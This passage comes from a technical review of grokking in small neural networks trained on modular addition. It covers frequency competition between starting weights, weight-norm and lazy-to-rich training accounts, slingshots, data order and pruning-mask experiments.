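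Each frequency's equations contain only its own sizes and misalignment, so at this stage the frequencies in a neuron grow without affecting each other. Neurons don't affect each other either, because the network's output is still too small to change the error that drives them all. Both kinds of independence end as the network begins to get answers right, because the remaining error then shrinks for every neuron at once. This may be part of the reason why the frequencies Ding and colleagues studied interact. The frequencies' independence also requires the complete table, because the mixed products between frequencies add up to exactly zero only when no pairs are missing. When some are missing, the data split can favour one frequency over another.

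Frequencies with larger weights grow faster, even relative to their size. In the earlier two-part example, a circuit that started twice as strong in each part stayed twice as strong while both circuits were small. Here the circuit has three parts, because the input weights count twice and the output weights once. The relative growth rate of α is 2pβ cos D, which rises with β.

Suppose that p = 23, D = 0 and α = √2·β, a proportion that the equations preserve. Then β′ = 2pβ², and the solution is β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t), where β₀ is the starting value. Two frequencies whose output sizes start 10% apart develop as follows:

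| Time | β from a start of 0.010 | β from a start of 0.011 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 1.41 |
| 1.9 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 3.59 |

The larger frequency started 10% ahead and is now 3.6 times the size of the smaller one. Under the formula, its size would become infinite at about t = 1.98, which doesn't happen in a real network. The approximation fails before then because the weights become large enough for the network's answers to depend on its inputs, so the equations explain how one frequency gets ahead but don't describe the finished network.

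### Size against phase

Misalignment slows a frequency's growth, because both of its sizes grow in proportion to cos D. When D is above 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, so the sizes shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring D below 90 degrees, and then they start to grow.

The equations keep α²β sin D constant, so a frequency's misalignment, D, has to fall as its weights grow. If α and β start out equal and D starts at 60 degrees, D falls to about 3.5 degrees by the time β has doubled. He et al. use an equivalent law to show that the phases can line up while the weights are still small enough for the approximation to hold.

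Their main result about competition, Corollary 6.1, is that when all frequencies in a neuron start with equal sizes and random phases, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The time this takes is roughly proportional to log p/(pκ), where κ is the common starting size, so halving κ about doubles the time. The proof assumes tiny starting weights, training on all pairs, neurons that square their input, gradient flow, and some further conditions that He and colleagues describe as mild.

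Equal starting sizes are a strong assumption. A random neuron's frequencies differ in size as well as phase, and the largest frequency often isn't the best aligned. The time at which the equations send a frequency to infinity measures how quickly it grows. With p = 23 and α and β starting out equal, a frequency with a starting size of 0.010 takes about 2.71 with perfect alignment, 2.93 with a misalignment of 60 degrees and 3.9 with 120 degrees. A frequency that starts at 0.011 with a misalignment of 60 degrees takes 2.67, slightly less than the perfectly aligned one that starts at 0.010.

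In this example, a 10% advantage in size outweighs a phase disadvantage of more than 60 degrees. Frequencies in a random neuron usually differ in size by far more than 10%. With normally distributed weights, the standard deviation of a frequency's size within one neuron's input or output weights is about half the mean. The corollary assumes equal sizes, so it leaves out much of what would decide the competition in an ordinary network. But a badly misaligned frequency is still at a large disadvantage, so size alone doesn't reliably predict the winner either.

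He and colleagues' experiments broadly agree with this picture. They show the history of one neuron, whose winning frequency started with a comparatively large size and a small misalignment. They also mapped how large a frequency becomes after a fixed training time from various starting points, and found that it became largest when its starting size was large and its misalignment small. Counting how many neurons in a network end on the frequency that the equations predict would be a stronger test.

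### From squared inputs to an ordinary network

The equations describe neurons that square their input, but most of He and colleagues' experiments use ReLU, a common rule that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They used AdamW to train a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron ended with a single frequency and an output phase close to twice its input phase, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

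"Winning" therefore means something different here than in Ding and colleagues' study, where most frequencies disappeared from the network's embedding. In He and colleagues' network, every frequency survives somewhere, and the competition determines which one each neuron carries. The starting weights could decide all 512 of these competitions without much effect on the network's overall performance.

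To justify studying squared inputs, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but dropped to about 4%, the rate for random guessing modulo 23, with the plain input or its cube. The trained network apparently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which squaring also provides.

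This similarity holds more for the finished network than for how it forms. Training is unstable in practice when neurons square their inputs, because a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases outgrow all the others. ReLU avoids this problem but makes the frequencies less independent. For example, a ReLU neuron that starts with only frequency 1 acquires small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5. He and colleagues prove that, for large p, the push towards such multiples falls off with the square of the multiple.

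This leakage might explain why Ding and colleagues saw frequencies revive from almost zero. Under the equations for squared inputs, a frequency that starts at exactly zero stays there, and one that starts near zero would take a very long time to catch up. Leakage from a strong frequency could provide the initial growth these frequencies lack. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Three stages of grokking

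These results don't directly concern the delay in grokking, because they come from training on the complete table. To produce a delay, He and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a random 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. They divide the run into three stages.

The first stage is memorization. Like Minegishi and colleagues' MLP, this network treats 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 as the same question, so it gets twice the training on a pair when both orders are in the training set. It learned these pairs first, within about 1,000 steps, while its accuracy on training pairs that appear in only one order fell to zero. It memorized those afterwards. By the end of this stage, around step 2,200, it correctly answered all the training pairs and every test pair whose mirror image was in the training set. Its test accuracy was therefore about 70%, although it failed on every test pair that it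 had not trained on in either order.

By then, the competition between frequencies was mostly over. Each neuron had begun to show one main frequency, with much noise at the others. He and colleagues describe this as a perturbed version of the solution the network finds when trained on the complete table.

During the second stage, the main frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The overall size of the weights still increases, which shows that the loss gradient is still acting on them. Test loss falls sharply. The third stage begins around step 10,000, when the training loss is close to zero and little opposes weight decay. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly rises to 100%.

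In this account, the starting weights help determine which frequency leads in each neuron, and the leaders have emerged by the end of memorization. How long generalization takes after that depends mainly on how quickly weight decay removes the rest. The starting weights could still affect the timing, because if the leading frequencies are only slightly ahead, there may be more to remove and the cleanup may take longer. Showing this would require measuring the leads in many seeds and comparing them with t_gen, but the three-stage account rests on a detailed description of one run.

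The delay in that run was also mild. About 132 of the 529 pairs were in the test set, and at 70% accuracy the network had roughly 40 left to learn after memorization. By the step counts, t_gen/t_mem was only about five. Ding and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and chose a large weight decay so that their networks would generalize quickly. Nanda and colleagues' transformer showed no delay with training sets this large, although the threshold may well differ between architectures. So the best evidence that starting size and phase pick the frequencies comes from settings with a short delay or none.

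### Beyond modular addition

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the theory to all finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, one member must change nothing, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo p is one example. Another is the set of 24 ways to rearrange four objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. In the second group, the order of the rearrangements matters, so the network needs separate weights for its two inputs.

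The counterparts of frequencies are called irreducible representations. Each one assigns a matrix to each member of the group, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If the order of combination never matters, as in addition, these matrices are single numbers and work like the familiar waves. Other groups also have representations with larger matrices.

He and colleagues again assume neurons that square their input and a network that trains on the complete table. They hold the overall size of each neuron's weights fixed and small at first, so only the pattern of the weights changes. They prove that, from random starting weights, each neuron ends with probability one on a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image, but the theorem doesn't predict which one.

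For groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, they prove that every nontrivial representation is equally likely to win, provided that none of these is its own mirror image. This confirms the symmetry argument and extends it to some moduli that aren't prime. They also prove that the representation with the largest starting size wins if all phases start aligned and each representation's input and output sizes match. The earlier corollary covers the complementary case, in which the sizes are equal and the phases differ. Both vary in an ordinary random start, so a theorem that predicts the winner there would have to account for how an advantage in size compares with an advantage in phase.

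The new result also ties the speed of the competition to the size of the winner's initial lead. He and colleagues bound the time the winner takes to become 100 times as large as its nearest rival. The term for rival representations in that bound is about a third larger if the winner starts 1% ahead than if it starts 10% ahead. That term is also inversely proportional to the winner's starting size. Here the starting weights affect when a neuron specializes, which is a different event from the network generalizing.

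Groups in which the order of operations matters provide a useful test, because their representations are not all interchangeable. For the group of rearrangements of four objects, He and colleagues found that larger representations won more often, even though those with smaller matrices can reach higher values of the quantity that training increases. This is evidence that the highest reachable value does not decide which representations win.

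The proposed explanation is starting size. A representation with larger matrices has more coefficients, so random weights give it a larger total size, and the competition then amplifies this advantage. A calculation of the average starting sizes and the observed frequencies of the winners support this explanation but don't prove it. Still, in this case the representation with the better starting position isn't the one with the better final result, and the starting position seems to matter more.

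He and colleagues list open problems, including a rigorous analysis of separate training and test sets and of the delay before generalization.

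## The case that the course of training decides

A theory of which frequencies a network ends up using does not explain why it generalizes so long after it memorizes. Most explanations of the delay do not depend on the particular values of the starting weights. Some attribute the delay to broad properties of the setup, such as the overall size of the weights, the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay. Others attribute it to chance events during training.

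### Starting too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the norm of a network's weights. At each of many norms, they hold the norm fixed, train only the direction of the weights, and record the final training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is shaped like an L. It is high when the norm is too small for the network to fit the data, then drops to near zero and stays there as the norm grows. The test loss is shaped like a U, because it is low only in a middle range of norms.

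A network that starts above this middle range can fit its training set without shrinking. Once it has fit the set, the training loss has almost no gradient, and mainly weight decay moves the weights. At a decay rate γ, the norm falls from its starting value w₀ as w₀e^(−γt), so it reaches the critical norm w_c at about t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. If γ = 0.01 and the network starts at twice the critical norm, this takes about 69 units of time. Halving the weight decay doubles that time, and so does starting at four times the critical norm instead of twice.

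Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another one. When its starting weights were half the standard size, it generalized quickly with or without weight decay. When they were twice the standard size, it never generalized without weight decay, but it generalized late with a little and sooner with more. They also delayed generalization on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. They almost removed the delay from Nanda and colleagues' transformer by starting its weights at 0.8 times their usual norm and holding the norm there.

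The starting norm barely varies between seeds in an experiment, because they all share the same initialization scale and the norm sums over so many weights that random differences nearly cancel out. If the 115,000 weights of Minegishi and colleagues' perceptron all came from one normal distribution, the standard deviation of the starting norm would be about 0.2% of its mean. For a network that starts at twice the critical norm, that would change the wait by about 0.3%, according to the formula. The typical spread between seeds in the five-seed reruns described earlier was 8%. So the starting norm can determine whether a setting produces a delay, but it can hardly explain why one seed groks later than another in the same setting.

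Liu and colleagues' own appendix also supports this view. They trained the transformer with weight decays spanning roughly two orders of magnitude, and for each seed the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay. But some seeds consistently took longer than others, so the time also depends on something the seed fixes, either the starting weights or the data split.

### Circuits that need less weight

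In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) focus on the solutions a network can learn. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both get every training pair right. Even then, raising the right answer's score further above the others lowers the training loss, but it takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces larger scores from the same weight norm, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient.

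Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to give the right answer a certain lead, and a generalizing circuit needs a norm of 20 for the same lead. If the penalty is half the squared norm, it is 450 for the first circuit and 200 for the second, so shifting weight to the generalizing circuit lowers the total loss even though both are already correct on the training set. For a delay to occur, the network must also learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked both conditions in a simulation where each circuit's strength is a product of two numbers, as in the two-part example earlier. The delay disappeared when both circuits grew at the same speed, and the generalizing circuit never took over when it was the less efficient one.

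A generalizing circuit needs no changes when the training set grows, while a memorizing circuit needs extra weight for almost every new pair. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which the two circuits need the same total weight, and below which memorizing needs less.

This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could lose a solution it had already learned. They trained transformers on all the pairs modulo 113 until test accuracy reached 100%, and then continued training on only a subset of them. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". As they had also predicted, the drop came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

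Ungrokking is a problem for a strong version of the lottery-ticket view, which holds that a good subnetwork is enough to secure generalization. The networks that ungrokked already had a finished generalizing circuit, far better than any subnetwork a random start could provide. Training dismantled it because the data no longer justified the size of the weights it needed.

Varma and colleagues still leave the starting weights a role. The efficiencies they measured varied considerably between seeds. They speculate that many generalizing circuits exist, for instance with different sets of frequencies, and that the random initialization determines which one training finds. If so, a network whose seed led to an inefficient circuit would need more data before generalizing became more efficient than memorizing. They didn't measure the starting weights and relate them to the final efficiency, so this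 explanation is a guess.

Varma and colleagues' explanation also depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' division run used none. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits for some other reason, and that without weight decay this effect would act alone and more slowly.

### Fitting the data with ready-made features

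Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. A network's features are the quantities it computes from its input on the way to an answer. In lazy training, the weights move so little that these features stay as they were at the start, and the network only learns how to combine them. Its output is then close to

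f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f for the sensitivity of the output to each weight. This is a linear model. It makes the same predictions as a kernel method, which answers a new question by comparing it with every training example, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. In rich training, the features themselves change.

Multiplying a network's output by a large number α makes training lazier, meaning that the network fits its data with smaller changes to its weights. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, that both start at 1, its output is α(uv − 1), and the correct output is 1. With α = 1, the product uv has to reach 2, so each weight grows by 41%. With α = 100, the product only has to reach 1.01, so each weight grows by 0.5%.

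According to Kumar and colleagues, a network groks when it first fits its training set lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and only later learns better ones. The training set must be large enough to make generalizing possible, but not so large that the network generalizes as soon as it fits the set. They trained a perceptron with 100 neurons on 90% of the pairs modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm rose, so a falling norm cannot be the general cause. Changing α alone lengthened or removed the delay before generalizing, both in this perceptron and in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

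Kumar and colleagues conclude that large starting weights matter because they make training lazy. In one simple network, the amount of feature learning depended mainly on α times the square of the initialization scale, so halving the scale and quadrupling α had little net effect. Lazy training seems a better explanation than the norm itself because it also covers cases in which the norm rises. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between norm and delay as unclear.

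In this account, luck could matter because some draws of the starting weights might give features that suit the task better than others. Kumar and colleagues show how much this match matters by inventing labels for random inputs and ranking the possible label patterns by how easily the starting kernel could learn them. A network generalized at once when trained on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th, and never generalized on the 100th. But they built these labels to suit the network. In an ordinary experiment the task is given, and in a very wide network the starting kernel is practically the same for every draw.

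In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that lazy training cannot learn addition modulo p well from little data. Their proof relies on random starting weights favoring no number over another. Under that condition, a network that behaves like a kernel method must see at least a constant share of all the pairs to generalize, however large p is. Outside the lazy regime, a network that fits its training data without any very large weight needs a share that shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3). Random starting weights are therefore unlikely to provide features that already suit addition.

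Their measurements fit the theory. In a two-layer network, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training set, then changed drastically. Shrinking the starting weights enough eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy.

Later theoretical work develops the same idea. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase of training that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow phase in which the network drifts towards the rich solution while still fitting the training data. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which one can avoid by making the starting weights smaller relative to the targets.

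The proofs by He and colleagues about size and phase in the frequency lottery assume tiny starting weights, and the lazy-to-rich account predicts little or no delay with weights that small. So the starting weights most clearly determine the frequencies in a setting where there is little delay for them to affect.

### The same features with and without a delay

If a poor choice of scale causes the delay, removing the delay should leave the solution much the same. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Grokking vs. Learning* by multiplying all the starting weights by a common factor. They count a run as grokking if it takes more than twice as long to reach near-best test accuracy as near-best training accuracy. For a perceptron trained on 70% of the pairs modulo 113, grokking appeared once the multiplier reached about 0.4. At smaller multipliers, test accuracy followed training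 accuracy more closely, which they call steady learning.

Both kinds of run produced neurons with a single main frequency. The researchers measured this by splitting each neuron's weights into waves, squaring each wave's share of the total strength, and adding the squares. The result is 1 if a neuron uses one wave, 0.5 if it uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally, and close to 0 if it uses all the waves. The mean was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the others. However, this measure doesn't show which frequency a neuron has, so one seed might still end with different frequencies at two multipliers.

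The networks also stored these features differently. When the researchers pruned the finished networks, those trained with small multipliers kept their accuracy after losing more weights, and this advantage grew as the multiplier shrank. The advantage disappeared when the researchers increased the batch size from 64 to 200. Grokking therefore doesn't seem to produce a special or unusually compact solution.

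Manning-Coe and colleagues got a similar result with the Ising model of a magnet. Their network took a 16 by 16 grid of cells, each pointing up or down, and classified the magnet as ordered or disordered. Grokking began at a multiplier of about 3. Whether or not generalization was delayed, the neurons in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring cells point in opposite directions.

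### Grokking without a network

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), by Mallinar and colleagues, reports grokking in a recursive feature machine, a system that has no neurons and doesn't use gradient descent. The machine first fits the training examples with an ordinary kernel method. It then calculates which combinations of inputs most strongly affect its predictions, gives those combinations more weight in its measure of similarity, and fits the examples again. On modular arithmetic, repeating this took test accuracy from near zero to perfect in a fast transition.

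The machine gradually learns what Mallinar and colleagues call block-circulant features. In a circulant table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a table is a sum of waves, so these features are closely related to the frequencies in neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues also found block-circulant features in neural networks trained on the same tasks.

A recursive feature machine has no network, so it cannot contain a lucky subnetwork. In its standard form, it also has no random starting weights, because it begins by treating all inputs alike. Any difference between two runs then comes from the choice of training pairs. So neither a lucky subnetwork nor a lucky start is necessary for sudden, late generalization on this task. This leaves open the narrower claim that gradient descent in a neural network builds its features by strengthening parts that happened to be favourable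 at the start.

### Waves from the statistics of the data

He and colleagues described each neuron's weights as waves because earlier work had found waves in trained networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues instead derived the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026), starting from simple statistics they call probability signatures. One signature is the probability of each combination of second number and answer, given the first number.

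For the complete addition table, this statistic is a shift. Modulo 7, when the first number is 2, the second numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on give the answers 2, 3, 4 and so on. Waves are the patterns that every such shift leaves intact except for their phase. Wang and colleagues show that when the starting weights are small, these shifts dominate the gradient. Each frequency then grows independently of the others, as in He and colleagues' equations.

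The equations for one frequency work like the three-part circuit described earlier, with one part for each of the two inputs and one for the output. If all three start at the same size s with their phases aligned, the rate of change of s is Cs² − λs, where C depends on the task and λ is the weight decay. The frequency grows only if s is larger than λ/C, so stronger weight decay raises the starting size it needs to survive.

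In their experiments, the training set contained 80% of the pairs, and a tenth of these had random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorized the whole training set, including the random labels, and got no test pairs right. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it learned almost everything, including the test pairs. At 0.0005, it generalized and forgot the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Most neurons shrank to nearly nothing, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency.

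Wang and colleagues explain why the weights become periodic, but in their equations the random differences between starting weights still determine which frequencies pass the threshold. Missing pairs and wrong labels add an error that averages to zero over all possible training sets but not in any single one, so the data split can also affect which frequencies pass.

### Searching by chance

Under the explanations so far, two runs with the same scale, weight decay and data should behave similarly. In other explanations, noise during training is the deciding factor.

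Beren Millidge proposed in a 2022 blog post, *Grokking 'grokking'*, that training is a random walk, which Varma and colleagues describe as a walk among optimal solutions. Once a network fits its training set, many settings of its weights fit equally well. Noise moves the network from one to another until it reaches one that generalizes. The starting weights would then matter little, since after a long enough walk the network's position no longer depends on where it began.

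In the simplest version of this case, the network has the same small chance of finding the solution at every training step. The standard deviation of the waiting time would then be about as large as the mean, but in the five-seed reruns it was only 8% of the mean in the typical setting. The spread is narrower if the search has to pass through many chance stages in sequence. However, it would take about 150 stages of equal average length to bring the spread down to 8%, and a search with that many stages would look much like gradual progress.

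A stronger objection is that networks can grok with hardly any noise. Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked with only rounding errors to drive a random walk, and Kumar and colleagues' perceptron grokked under plain gradient descent. Grokking therefore doesn't require batch noise, though batch noise may speed up or redirect a search.

Networks also improve during the plateau, as Nanda and colleagues showed with a measure based on the five final frequencies. This result calls for some caution because they chose the frequencies after seeing the finished network, and even a random walk gets closer over time to wherever it ends. But we wouldn't expect a random walk to improve the network's answers along the way. Nanda and Lieberum also observed that the network relied more and more on one of these frequencies to answer its training questions, as we would expect if the training loss were building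 the circuit.

This reply may not hold for every task. Manning-Coe and colleagues saw their networks develop during the plateau in modular addition, but found no sign of such development in the Ising task. They suggest looking for other measures that might reveal hidden progress there. Without that evidence, we can't rule out that networks find the solution to the Ising task by chance.

### Slingshots

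*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak et al., 2022) linked grokking to an instability in adaptive optimizers such as Adam and AdamW. These optimizers divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a steady gradient of 0.001 moves a weight about as far as a steady gradient of 1. Late in training, when the gradients are tiny, the steps can stay large enough to destabilize a network that already fits its data. The loss spikes, the weight norm rises rapidly, and the network settles at different weights. In the paper's experiments, generalization tended to occur with these episodes.

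Slingshots can't be necessary either, because Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent, which has no such division. Varma and colleagues used AdamW and saw no slingshots in most of their runs. The slingshot explanation is most plausible for adaptive optimizers without weight decay, where something else must move the network away from its memorized solution. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still poorly understood how adaptive optimizers induce grokking.

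An instability can also be deterministic. If a run uses all its data at every step, its starting weights and data determine when slingshots occur, apart from the effects of rounding. Slingshots could therefore turn differences in starting weights into differences in timing. They might also magnify rounding errors until two copies of the same run develop differently.

### The order of the examples

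The independent researcher Jordan LeDoux makes the boldest claim for the role of training. In *The Order Is The Message* (March 2026), LeDoux argues that the order of the examples is a major cause of the delay before grokking in networks trained on small batches.

When a network trains on batch A and then on batch B, the first step changes the point at which it computes the second gradient. To a good approximation, that second gradient is

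∇L_B − ηH_B∇L_A,

where ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the gradients of the two batches at the original weights, η is the step size, and H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights change. Swapping the batches changes the second term. If the order is the same in every epoch, LeDoux argues, these terms keep pushing in a consistent direction. If it changes every time, they mostly cancel. A hundred equal pushes in one direction add up to 100, and a hundred in random directions to about 10.

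The main experiment used addition modulo 9,973. A two-layer transformer trained on 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of the total, in batches of 256 for up to 5,000 epochs. Four runs had the same starting weights and training pairs, and differed only in order:

- With the pairs sorted so that first numbers 99 apart came next to each other, the network reached 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 487.
- With one random order repeated in every epoch, it did so at epoch 659.
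- With a new random order in every epoch, which is standard practice, it memorized the training pairs and had a test accuracy of 0.30% after 5,000 epochs.
- With the pairs sorted by their answers, it learned neither the training pairs nor the test pairs.

LeDoux repeated the two successful orders with six seeds each, and 11 of the 12 runs generalized within 700 epochs. The comparison depends on the run with fresh shuffling, which used only one seed.

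The sorted order also determined the strongest frequency in the embedding. It was 101 (9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number) for all six seeds, although each had different starting weights and a different set of pairs. Here an experimenter overrode any bias in the starting weights toward particular frequencies, as Ding and colleagues did by enlarging one frequency before training.

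But the sorted order also changes which pairs share a batch. Each first number occurs in about 30 training pairs, so a batch of 256 contains only eight or nine first numbers, mostly spaced 99 apart. At frequency 101, numbers 99 apart differ in phase by less than one degree. Every batch therefore contains first numbers at nearly the same point of that wave, which could favour the frequency even if the order of the batches had no effect. Repeating one random order also fixes which pairs share a batch. Keeping the batches intact and shuffling only their sequence would separate the effect of batch order from the effect of batch membership.

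The main experiment also probably doesn't concern the usual delay. LeDoux attributes its delay entirely to the order of the training data, but the run with fresh shuffling never generalized, so the experiment compares runs that generalized with one that didn't. The successful runs also had a delay. With the sorted order, training accuracy reached 90% by about epoch 140, while test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. LeDoux argues that the network wasn't memorizing during that time, because its main frequency had appeared by epoch 3 and it was still adding others.

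LeDoux's smaller experiment is closer to ordinary grokking studies. It used 2,500 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 and averaged over five seeds. The numbers of epochs to finish were:

| Order of examples | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.05 | Weight decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, repeated | 230 | 390 | 1,375 |
| Random, repeated | 230 | 381 | 1,206 |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 253 | 437 | 1,776 |

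Repeating the data order instead of reshuffling it reduced the number of epochs by between 9% and 32%. Cutting weight decay to a tenth made the reshuffled runs take seven times as long. With a reasonable amount of data, order has a modest effect on the timing, and weight decay has a much larger one.

LeDoux accepts that data order doesn't explain every case of grokking, since networks grok when every step uses the whole training set and kernel machines grok without gradient steps. He adds that full-batch training keeps a version of the second term, in which the whole data set's gradient interacts with itself. That may be true, but this version doesn't depend on order, so it can't support the claim that shuffling causes the delay. His argument therefore supports a claim only about small-batch training, where a consistent sequence of batches can speed up generalization and perhaps determine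 which frequencies the network uses.

### Near the boundary

Noise can also matter when training favours memorizing and generalizing almost equally. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases by training networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. They tried 20 training-set sizes with ten seeds each. At least six of the 200 runs ended with partial generalization, which they call "semi-grokking", and one example levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or improved in several stages, before generalizing fully.

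In this region, a seed that leads to a slightly less efficient circuit can keep a network from grokking, at least within the time allowed. Small disturbances during training could do the same. In a different setting, some of Ootani's networks changed outcome when only the order of summation changed, so even rounding can be enough. Noise could therefore plausibly decide the outcome in this region, though it isn't a general cause of grokking. Varma and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often noise does so, because changing the seed also changed the starting weights. Measuring that would require training many copies from the same weights on the same pairs near the critical size, and varying only the noise.

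## Does a pruning mask reveal something present at the start?

Minegishi and colleagues almost removed the delay with a grokked ticket, but they took its mask from a network that had already generalized, so the speedup has two possible explanations. The starting weights may have already contained a favoured subnetwork, which the mask uncovers. Or training may have built the solution, and the mask supplies part of it, so the network doesn't have to learn that part again.

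A mask is large enough to hold such information. Specifying which 40% of 115,000 weights to keep takes about 112,000 bits, while listing every answer in the addition table modulo 67 takes about 27,000. The mask could contain much of the rule that the network learned, but it can't simply be a copy of the test answers, because the network never trained on them.

### Four ways to separate the mask from the weights

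An experimenter can take a ticket apart in several ways:

- Give the same mask fresh random weights. If the ticket still generalizes early, it didn't need the original values.
- Shuffle the mask within each layer, which destroys only its pattern. If the shuffled ticket is just as fast, the pattern doesn't matter.
- Move the mask to a network with another seed. This also supplies new weights, but the second network can be trained to produce its own mask, which gives a standard for judging the borrowed one.
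- Take the mask early, before the network generalizes. If it works, the choice of connections was already visible before the network had the solution.

A failed fresh-weights test is harder to interpret than a passed one. In the earlier four-weight example, training took the third weight from 0.1 to −0.9, and the mask kept it. If the fresh starting value were −0.2, the weight would already have the right sign. If it were 0.5, the weight would have to move further than before. So a ticket could do worse with fresh weights because the old ones were unusually good starting values, or only because the mask was based on where training took the old ones.

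Minegishi and colleagues ran the last of these tests, but their paper and its appendices don't report the other three. Their use of random masks is close to the shuffling test, but the masks may not match the ticket layer by layer.

### What the grokked-ticket experiments tested

The early masks did worse than the late ones, so at least some of the useful information in a mask arrives during training. The network's frequencies could still be determined early. A frequency that starts slightly stronger than the others may be certain to prevail long before its connections are among the largest in the network, and magnitude pruning would not detect it until then. The transformer's mask from epoch 10,000 worked nearly as well as much later ones, so the useful pattern can be visible before training ends.

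One of two further experiments in an early version of the paper looked at neurons whose incoming weights had all become zero. These dead neurons accounted for 18.75% of the connections, which is the share belonging to nine of the network's 48 neurons. Perhaps the mask was useful mainly because it showed which neurons the network could do without.

When Minegishi and colleagues removed only the connections of the dead neurons, the network did not generalize sooner. The ticket still generalized about as fast as before when they restored only those connections. The useful information must therefore be in which connections the mask keeps among the remaining neurons.

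The other experiment applied edge-popup, which selects connections without changing their values, to each network's random starting weights and to its weights from epoch 400, by which time the network had memorized the training pairs but generalized poorly. Edge-popup found a selection of connections that generalized in the memorizing weights at all four widths the researchers tried, but did not find one in the starting weights of the narrower networks.

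This is direct evidence that the first 400 epochs added something useful, at least in narrow networks. The starting weights may still have contained a good selection of connections that edge-popup missed, since it searches by small adjustments. The search also discarded a fixed 60% of the connections, and another share might have worked better. Still, the same search succeeded after memorization and failed before it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning only uncovers a circuit that was there from the start.

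### Fresh weights and signs in image classifiers

Researchers have run the missing tests on image classifiers, beginning with Frankle and Carbin's pruned digit classifier. Its original starting values mattered more for speed than for accuracy. With them, it reached its lowest validation loss about 2.5 times as fast as with new random ones and was half a percentage point more accurate.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that most of the benefit of the original starting weights came from their signs. The ticket still trained well when they replaced the surviving weights with new random values, or gave them all the same magnitude, as long as each weight kept its original sign. The signs are still a property of the starting weights, but they are much less specific than a lucky set of values.

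They also found masks that work when applied to the untrained starting weights. One kind keeps the weights that are large after training and have the same sign as at the start. Such masks gave 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on small colour photographs, compared with 10% for guessing on either.

Their explanation is that masking does part of what training does. In the four-weight example, training took the second weight from −0.5 to −0.05 and the fourth from 0.4 to 0.1. The mask sets both to zero, which makes most of the same change in one step. A masked network can therefore perform well at step 0 even though the starting network did not, because the mask has already moved 60% or more of its weights close to their trained values.

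### Rewinding and relearning

In larger networks, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values can fail to produce a ticket that matches the full network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, instead reset the weights to the values they had between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training, which produced matching tickets in cases where resetting to the start had failed. For example, the researchers removed 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, without losing accuracy.

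A few hundred or a few thousand steps of ordinary training thus supply something these networks' starting weights lack, which fits the linear-path experiments described earlier. If this held for grokking too, it would weaken the causal reading. However, modular addition networks are small, and Minegishi and colleagues did get working tickets by rewinding all the way to the starting weights.

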